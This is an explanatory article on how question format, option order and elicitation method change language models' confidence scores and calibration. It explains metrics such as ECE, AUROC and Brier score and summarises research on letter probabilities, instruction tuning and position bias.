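# How question format and elicitation method change language models' assessment of their own correctness

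## What does it mean for a language model to assess its own answer, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers also try to obtain a number for how likely each answer is to be right, called the model's confidence. Readers can use this number to decide which answers to check, and programs can use it to decide whether to act, ask a human, or abstain (give no answer).

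To measure a language model's self-assessment, a researcher extracts a number from the model that represents its confidence in an answer, checks whether the answer was right, and repeats this over hundreds or thousands of questions. This does not require the model to reflect on its answer as a person would. The number can come from several sources, which often give different results, and each result changes with the wording and layout of the question. Developers rarely publish such measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found none that reported whether confidence matched the rate of right answers. They offer the review as an illustration, so there may be exceptions.

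### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. This repeats until the model produces a stop token, and the tokens added along the way make up the answer.

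The sampling temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax step. At temperature 1, sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigns it, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. At temperature 0, the model always picks the single most likely token (greedy decoding), so the answer is the same every time, apart from small numerical effects.

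Some invented numbers show how an answer gets a probability. Suppose the text so far is "The first US president was", and the model gives the token "George" a probability of 0.80 and "Washington" 0.12. Suppose also that, once "George" is in place, "Washington" gets 0.95. The probability of the whole string "George Washington" is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. In general, for a question *x* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens,

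$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Long answers multiply more factors below one and so come out lower. Many researchers correct for this by taking the *n*-th root, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is √0.76, or about 0.87. The 0.12 on plain "Washington" belongs to the same answer in a different wording, a splitting of probability that researchers call surface-form competition.

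Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Most developers then train it further on instructions and good replies, often with human ratings of its output (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. The type of model limits which measurements are possible. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five base models for an answer and a probability in a fixed layout, and for three of the five they could use fewer than 40% of the replies. Researchers who work with base models often put a few solved examples before the question to establish the layout (few-shot prompting). A zero-shot prompt has no examples.

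### One question in four forms

Much of the research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Its running example is the question about the first US president, and the table gives the four most important forms of that question in simplified wording.

| Form | Text the model receives | Quantity the researcher reads |
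|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | Who was the first US president? (A) John Adams (B) George Washington (C) Thomas Jefferson (D) Benjamin Franklin. Answer: | Letter probability: the probability of each letter as the next token |
| Free-form | Who was the first US president? Answer: | Answer-string probability: the probability of the words of the answer |
| True/false | Who was the first US president? Suggested answer: George Washington. Is the suggestion (A) true or (B) false? | P(True): the probability of the token that stands for "true" |
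| Request for a number | Who was the first US president? Give a short answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is right. | Stated confidence: the number in the model's reply |

When a question has lettered options, the model doesn't need to write anything. The researcher ends the prompt at "Answer:" and looks up the probability of each of the four letters as the next token. Suppose these are 0.04, 0.72, 0.03 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not options. Dividing (B)'s 0.72 by the four letters' total of 0.80 gives it a letter probability of 0.90. Because this is a share among the listed options, the top option's letter probability is always at least 0.25 when there are four, however obscure the question.

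A free-form question lets the model answer in its own words, and the probability of the answer string comes from multiplying its token probabilities, as above. If the model writes out reasoning before answering, the usual practice is to count only the tokens of the final answer, each conditional on the reasoning before it, as in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025). Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of the product. Either way, the result measures how probable a particular wording is, which, as they note, need not be the probability that the answer is right.

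Measuring P(True) takes two steps. A researcher first obtains an answer, for instance by sampling one from the model, and then gives the model the question and answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues label the two replies (A) and (B) and use the probability of (A). *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model reply with the word "True" or "False" instead, and computes the score as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* uses the probability of "True" without rescaling. If "True" has probability 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the rescaled score is 0.75 and the unscaled score is 0.60, so two studies can both report "P(True)" but calculate it differently. The answer being judged doesn't have to come from the model. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit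 way to distinguish tokens they generated from tokens someone else supplied.

Stated confidence is the only one of the four that needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot. The request can come in the same prompt as the question, as in Kim and Kang's experiments, or in a follow-up message after the model has answered, as in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Researchers also choose the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) ask for a whole number between two limits and tell the model that the lower one means no confidence and the upper one certainty. A program then has to find the number in the reply, and researchers usually drop replies where it fails. The model generates the digits token by token, like any other text, so a reply of "0.9" means that "0.9" was likely text at that point, and the probability of those tokens may be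 quite different from 0.9.

A researcher can also sample many answers to one question and use the share that agree as the confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods: ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement among repeated answers and four use the model's statements about itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count behaviour such as hedging or refusing, since that is often all a user sees.

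All of these methods assess whether a given answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues also studied whether a model can predict its ability to answer a question. They trained an extra output on the model to predict, before it gave any answer, how often its sampled answers would be right. They called this quantity P(IK), for "I know".

### Calibration and ranking

Each of these scores must be compared with whether the answer was right. This is trivial to determine for lettered options, but free-form answers require a rule. Kim and Kang ignore case and punctuation, then count an answer as right if it equals an accepted answer or if either string contains the other. "George Washington, the first president" is therefore right when the accepted answer is "George Washington", though it would fail exact matching.

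A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

The commonest summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

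$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* the total. Zero is perfect. Take ten invented answers, six of them right, at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
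| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.13. If all ten answers instead had a confidence of 0.73, they would form a single group with an accuracy of 0.60, and the ECE would again be 0.13. But only the original scores help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because they rank most of the right answers above most of the wrong ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the first set, each of the four right answers at 0.9 has higher confidence than three wrong answers and ties with one, which gives 3.5 points. Each of the two right answers at 0.6 has higher confidence than two wrong answers and ties with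 one, which gives 2.5. The total is 19 points out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.79. In the second set, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. It responds to calibration and to ranking together. Two further ways of scoring the same ten answers complete the comparison:

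| Confidence assigned to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, as above | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 0.73 for all | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 for all | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 for the right answers, 0.1 for the wrong | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

As the third row shows, anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get an ECE of zero by reporting that figure every time, which is a known weakness of the metric. The last row has perfect ranking and a very poor ECE, but it is easier to repair than the third. A researcher can use other questions to fit a correction that turns 0.2 into something near 1 and 0.1 into something near 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling, a simple correction of this sort that divides the model's scores by one fitted constant. No such correction can rank the third row's ten identical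 numbers. Someone who acts on a stated "70%" needs calibration, but ranking is enough for a program that sends the least certain tenth of its answers to a human.

### Why one ECE is hard to compare with another

The formula for ECE does not specify how to group the answers. Kadavath and colleagues sort the answers by confidence and cut them into ten groups of equal size. Kim and Kang, like Dai and Wang, cut the scale from 0 to 1 into ten intervals of equal width. This choice can change the ECE even if the model's answers and confidence stay the same. If the first set of ten answers above is split by confidence into two equal halves, the upper half still has a gap of 0.10. The lower half combines the answers at 0.6, which were right slightly more often than their confidence implied, with those at 0.3, which were all wrong. These errors partly cancel, leaving a gap of 0.08, and the ECE falls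 from 0.13 to 0.09.

The choice of groups changes real measurements by similar amounts. Dai and Wang scored the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The same replies gave an ECE of 0.082 with equal-width groups and 0.051 with equal-count groups. Going from ten equal-width groups to twenty raised the ECE from 0.082 to 0.102 in their table, although their text puts the change at only about 13%. The effect is large because the model's stated confidence is concentrated at a few round values, which leaves most groups nearly empty.

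Small groups also inflate the ECE by chance. If each answer is in its own group, a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7 gives a gap of 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, which averages 0.42. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-count groups consistently gave less of this kind of bias than equal-width groups on simulated data modelled on image classifiers, and that the best number of groups depended on the sample size. This favours the convention of Kadavath and colleagues, though the evidence does not come from language models.

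For multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from the probabilities of all the options, but compute ECE from only the most likely option, to match other work. They note that this makes the ECE larger than if they included every option. This is probably because many of the other options have probabilities near zero and are almost always wrong, so including them lowers the average gap between probability and accuracy.

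A model's score also depends on its accuracy. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q* and has accuracy *a*. Its ECE is |*a* − *q*| and its Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). With *q* at 0.9, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. One that is right 85% of the time has 0.05 and 0.13, although both models always report the same confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore compare two models on the questions that both got right or both got wrong, among other controls. They focus on comparing models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model that answers the same questions in two formats. When four options are shown, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the options alone can lower an overconfident model's ECE.

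## Why do the probabilities of option letters look well calibrated?

The best-known evidence that language models can assess their own answers comes from lettered multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. They also used MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Each prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers measured only the probabilities the model assigned to those letters.

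The largest models' letter probabilities were close to the rates at which the options were right, even on LogiQA, which is difficult for these models. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. There was no clear relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks, so easy questions alone don't explain the good results.

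Calibration was also worse with BIG-Bench's default prompt layout than with lettered options. The default layout puts the word "choice:" before each option instead of a letter, and the model has to write out the whole option. Both layouts show the options, so the improvement came from having letters to answer with.

The charts behind these results include every option's probability. Many wrong options have probabilities near zero, which probably makes the models look better calibrated than they would if the charts included only the chosen letters.

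### Next-token training and single-token answers

The explanation begins with the way developers train a base model. For each token in the training text, the training procedure applies a penalty of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose that a certain token follows a certain kind of text 70% of the time. The average penalty is then

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q),$$

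which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, at least for text like the training data.

A letter after "Answer:" is one token, and this training calibrates the probabilities of single tokens. The training text probably contains enough quizzes and exam papers with lettered answers for models to learn the pattern. Solved examples make a prompt look more like such a paper, which may be why five of them helped.

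Longer answers lose some of this advantage because errors in the token probabilities compound. If the correct probability for each of three tokens is 0.95 but the model gives 0.90, each token is off by 0.05, while the whole answer gets 0.73 instead of 0.86, an error of 0.13.

### One letter for several wordings

Option letters also avoid surface-form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer split its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a free-form question about the first US president and gives "George Washington" a probability of 0.45, "Washington" 0.35 and "John Adams" 0.10. The two correct wordings total 0.80, but the likeliest string has only 0.45. If the model is right on 80% of questions like this one, the probability of that string is 35 points too low. When the prompt lists George Washington as option (B), the letter B can receive the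 whole 0.80. If John Adams is the only other option, rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 raises B to 0.89.

Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial that the model sees the options before choosing, and would not expect a calibrated response otherwise. Their comparison with the BIG-Bench layout doesn't test this expectation, because that layout also shows the options.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition* and argued that it can change which option ranks first. One of their examples asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model that doesn't see these options may put most of its probability on "bathtub", leaving little for the rarer "whirlpool bath". Another example asks which North American country has the most people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model,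 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a short generic text, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity cancels out. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic text, its ratio is 200. "Puddle", with 0.004 and 0.0004, has a ratio of only 10, so "whirlpool bath" wins although its own probability is lower. (These numbers are invented.)

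With the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this ratio raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the ratio gave 53.5% accuracy, against 77.2% for the average log-probability of each option's tokens. The ratio can exceed one, so it can rank options but is not a probability that can be checked for calibration.

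Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, pointed out that a gain in accuracy doesn't show that competition between wordings was the cause. They measured the competition more directly by adding up the probabilities of all the listed options. The remainder is the most that other wordings could have taken. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it can't change the model's choice. For example, if a model puts 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45.

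They then compared three prompts on six models: the question alone, the question with the options in a sentence, and the question with lettered options. With one solved example, the lettered prompt raised the total probability of the listed options to nearly 100% for every model, but didn't consistently improve accuracy. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and Meta's OPT 30B, were most accurate with the question alone, the prompt that gave the options the lowest total probability. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was about equally accurate with all three prompts. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training on instructions, needed to see the options to do well.

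In another test on MMLU, models saw the options without the question. The total probability on the options rose from about 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 31%, not far from the 25% of a random guess. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the total by only 3. So the visible list mostly moves probability onto the listed answers, and the model uses the question to divide it among them. The list can remove competition between wordings without making the model better at finding the right answer. This work concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the good calibration in 2022 came from removing that competition.

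### From an option's text to its letter

A letter can stand for the different wordings of an option only if the model connects the option's content with its letter. Robinson and Wingate (2023) named this ability symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested it separately from knowledge, using a task that requires almost none. The prompt contains the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and then lists four colours with letters. All the models tested could write the colour itself without error, so a mistake in the lettered version comes from the format. Many models made few or no mistakes on this task but did far worse on MMLU, which suggests that their MMLU errors came from the questions rather than the format. A few models failed the colour task.

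The researchers also looked for where in the network the letter arises. They ran a model twice on the same question, with the right answer at (A) in one run and at (B) in the other. They then copied the model's internal state at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the predicted letter changed. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive. Within that layer, the effect came from a single attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A few heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then raised the chosen letter's score above the others.

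Unfamiliar labels made the process longer. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo model and a small Qwen model from Alibaba first gave probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the right letters only in later layers, the 29th in Olmo's case. The choice of labels and the order of the options can also change the final answer.

Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, the Olmo base model's accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100%. At 100,000 steps the right letter had the highest score, but only by a small margin. Further training widened the margin until the chosen letter had almost all the probability. A letter's probability therefore depends partly on how well the model has learned the format, even when its answers don't change. This may explain some of the improvement that Kadavath and colleagues saw with larger models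 and with solved examples, though they didn't test for it.

### What a letter probability leaves out

A letter probability is one option's share of the total for all the listed options, so multiplying every option's raw probability by the same number doesn't change it. For example, if every option becomes ten times less plausible, each letter probability stays the same.

Suppose a free-form question asks for the year of an obscure treaty. A model gives 0.10 to 1731, 0.02 to 1742, 0.01 each to 1750 and 1763, and spreads the remaining 0.86 over other years. A test-writer then offers these four years as options, one of which is right. If the choice of wrong years gives no hint about the right one, the probability of 1731 becomes 0.10 / 0.14, or 0.71. Both probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that over many such questions the model would be right 10% of the time without options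 and 71% of the time with them. The probability rises because the test-writer has ruled out all the other years, to which the model had given 0.86.

Using the raw letter probabilities without dividing by their sum doesn't recover the missing information, because a lettered prompt already moves nearly all the probability onto the letters. Kadavath and colleagues noted that the model only needs to weigh several concrete options against each other, and they found that replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration.

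Rescaling can also hide a prompt that isn't working. A letter with probability 0.004 when the four letters total 0.005 gets the same 0.80 as a letter with 0.72 when they total 0.90. In preliminary tests for *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that often none of the four letters was among a base model's 20 most likely next tokens. They wrote four versions of the prompt and compared them by the total probability on the letters. They still excluded the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, because its letter probabilities were too low to retrieve.

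Good calibration also doesn't require knowledge. A model that can't distinguish the right option from the other three, and gives each 25%, is calibrated because each option is right a quarter of the time. Its ECE is zero, although its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% confidence. A model that can rule out two options and splits its probability evenly between the others is also calibrated, and is right half the time. It may rule them out because they are implausible, without being able to produce the answer.

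### Letter probabilities after instruction tuning

The 2022 results come almost entirely from base models. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that chat models they had trained from the same base models with human feedback looked very badly calibrated. We would expect this from the change in training goal. Suppose that option (A) has a 60% chance of being right, option (B) has 40%, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks (A) with probability *q* earns 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) on average, which is highest at *q* = 1. Next-token training would have pushed *q* towards 0.6. Real reward schemes are more complicated, but Kadavath and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward.

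They then softened the chat models' probabilities with a temperature of 2.5, which largely fixed the calibration. Dividing the scores by a temperature *T* is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At *T* = 2.5, a letter's probability falls from 0.97 to 0.68 if the other three letters each had 0.01. A probability of 0.9999 falls only to 0.95. The options keep the same ranking by probability, so accuracy doesn't change. The same temperature worked on three benchmarks, which suggests that the human-feedback training had sharpened the probabilities in a fairly uniform way. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort them too much for a temperature adjustment to fix.

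Later work confirms the damage to calibration on newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the letter probabilities of six open models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's.

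| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

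Instruction tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. It raised the ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat template added another 0.03. After tuning, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.11, while Gemma 3 4B's was almost four times as high.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but the largest values fit an ECE calculated only over the chosen letters. A model that is right 58% of the time and always puts probability 1 on one letter has an ECE of 0.42 over its chosen letters and 0.21 over all four options. This doesn't affect the comparison between the three conditions, but it matters when comparing the figures with other studies. The Brier scores indicate how bad the miscalibration is. With the chat template, four of the six models answer 58% to 74% of the questions correctly but score between 0.20 and 0.42, worse than the 0.19 they would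 get by giving every option 25%.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) found that instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's confidence on MMLU without improving its accuracy, which was 71.8% for the base model and 71.7% for the tuned one. Tuning cut the entropy of the option probabilities from 0.43 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is an even spread over the options and 0 is certainty. The ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.21. They score each candidate answer by its likelihood, rescaled over the candidates. This definition fits both letters and full answer strings, so their result is weaker evidence about letters than the MMLU results above.

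Müller and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers on four multiple-choice benchmarks. (Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer.) Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, a pattern the researchers call polarization. Calibration was worse on multi-step problems, such as GPQA's graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU.

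Müller and colleagues found that the effect was largely absent in the instruction-tuned models that Mistral released from mid-2024 on. Older Mistral models did show it. Proskurina and colleagues found that the ECE of Mistral-7B rose from 0.01 to 0.22 on MMLU after tuning. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that option probabilities were highly calibrated for most models on one question set, but "actively anti-calibrated" for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

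Reasoning models also differed in the experiments of Müller and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities collapsed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their letter probabilities stayed at least as well calibrated as those of base models. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

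Müller and colleagues argue that a single temperature can't repair the probabilities once they have collapsed, because a correction can only work if higher scores still go with more right answers. Their charts alone can't show whether they do, because all scores from 0.9 to 1 are in one group. A temperature of 2.5 would move scores of 0.95 and 0.9999 far apart, so if answers at 0.9999 are right more often than those at 0.95, the scores still contain information that the correction could use. AUROC would show whether higher scores go with more right answers. Müller and colleagues calculated it but didn't use it as a criterion.

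## How much do option order, labels and first-token readings change the score?

The probability a model gives an answer letter applies to one printed version of the question. A model that relied only on content would give each option the same probability when the options were reordered, but most language models don't do this consistently. Researchers test them by rotating the options from ABCD to BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that every option appears once under every letter. A question flips if the model picks different content in different orders. For example, a question flips if the model answers (A) in all four rotations, because (A) holds a different option each time.

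### How often answers flip

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four instruction-tuned models 1,140 questions from MMLU (20 per subject) and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The models wrote their answers at temperature 0. The table gives each model's accuracy with the original option order and its flip rate, which is the share of questions on which its answer changed across the rotations.

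| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% | 96% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% | 95% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 31% | 89% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 55% | 77% | 30% |

Hosted models can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature 0, so a few of these flips may be unrelated to option order.

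Studies count flips differently, so their flip rates are hard to compare. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 questions, each with its options in eight orders (the four rotations of the original order and the four rotations of its reverse). For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, two orders gave different answers 28% of the time, but 55% of the questions got more than one answer across all eight orders.

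Shuffling the options changes more answers when there are more options. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compared the original order with a single shuffle, reading the answers from letter probabilities. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages by intent, Qwen3-8B changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17.0% with 20. A task with news topics gave similar results. Question difficulty also matters. The same model changed 44% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with only ten options.

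To find out which questions flip, Huang and colleagues also asked the model a separate yes/no question about each option. These scores can't depend on the order because each prompt contains only one option. In the 20-option tasks, more than a third of the questions flipped when the highest-scoring option's share of the total score was below 0.8, compared with 7% when it was at least 0.999. In over 90% of the flips, at least one of the two answers was among the three options with the highest separate scores. So reordering mostly changes the choice between a few options that already have high separate scores.

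Newer models still change their answers when the options are shuffled. Huang and colleagues tested three commercial "decision models", which return probabilities over the options without writing any text. Averaged over five benchmarks, shuffling changed 5% of the answers from Jev 1.13, 10% from Mercury Decide and 13% from GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer when the researchers repeated an identical request, so its changes came from the order.

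Results in English may also understate position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measured accuracy with the right answer at each position in turn. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen3-30B was almost equally accurate at every position in English, but its accuracy varied noticeably by position in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also had a stronger position bias outside English.

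### Flipping and favouring a letter

A model can flip often without favouring any letter. Hanna and Feng measure letter preference by putting the right answer under each letter in turn and taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies, known as RStd. It is zero if the model does equally well wherever the right answer appears. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points and its accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, but its flip rate barely changed, from 55% to 53%.

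The flip rate can also change while accuracy stays the same. In one of their methods, the model writes an answer without seeing the options, then matches it to one of them. This lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU from 20% to 13%, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. On ARC-Challenge, the same method raised Qwen2.5 7B's flip rate from 14% to 20% and lowered its accuracy from 89% to 84%.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an exact relation between flips and letter preference. If a question doesn't flip, its chosen option appears once under every letter, so its answers spread evenly. Only questions that flip can make some letters more common than others. Let *F* be the flip rate, *K* the number of options, and *g*(*r*) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter *r*. The share of all answers on that letter is then

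$$f(r) = (1-F)\cdot\frac{1}{K} + F\cdot g(r),$$

and the standard deviation of *f* across letters equals *F* times the standard deviation of *g*, which they call the positional skew.

The standard deviation of the letter shares can be the same for two models that change their answers at very different rates. Suppose one model flips on 20% of questions and 55% of its flipping answers are (A), while another flips on 60% of questions and 35% of its flipping answers are (A). If the remaining flipping answers are spread evenly over the other letters, the standard deviation is 0.035 for both models. Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew of the flipping answers in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped less often (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew followed each model's general preference for certain letters.

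Accuracy also limits how many questions can flip. Each question that flips produces at least one wrong answer among its *K* orders, so the flip rate can't exceed *K* times the error rate. With four options and 98% accuracy, at most 8% of the questions can flip. This makes order effects hard to detect in strong models on easy benchmarks.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order, for a total of 24,000 requests. A chi-squared test detected position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above this range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that when the test finds no bias there, the bias is unmeasurable rather than absent. A test for an overall preference for certain positions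 can also miss answers that change with option order without favouring any position.

### Separating the letter from the content

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the source of the best-known correction, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. Llama 30B, a base model, scored 53% on MMLU. Moving every right answer to (A) raised its accuracy to 68%, and moving every right answer to (D) lowered it to 41%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the right answer at (C), scoring 74%, and worst at (D), scoring 61%.

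A model may favour a letter such as "A" itself, or it may favour whichever option comes first. To separate these causes, one test scrambled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and another removed the letters and had the model answer with the option's text. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 without letters, which suggests that the letters were the main cause. Numbers lowered RStd only to 3.8, while lowercase letters raised it to 6.8 and letters in brackets raised it to 8.1. However, removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, and several other models still had a clear position preference without them.

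A later study of legal multiple-choice benchmarks, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), found that the bias depended more on position than on the label. The solved examples in a prompt can also introduce a preference. For example, Llama 30B was biased against (C) without examples and towards it after five. *ABCD* (2026) isolates such effects with questions made of random words, which have no meaningful answer. Models' answers still depend on the labels, the position of the answer and the distribution of correct letters in the examples.

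Zheng and colleagues don't need to know which cause applies, because rotation changes an option's letter and its position together. They treat an observed letter probability as a product of two factors, a prior for the letter and a preference for the content:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter } i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option under letter } i).$$

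They assume that the prior doesn't depend on which option is under the letter, and that the content preference doesn't depend on the order.

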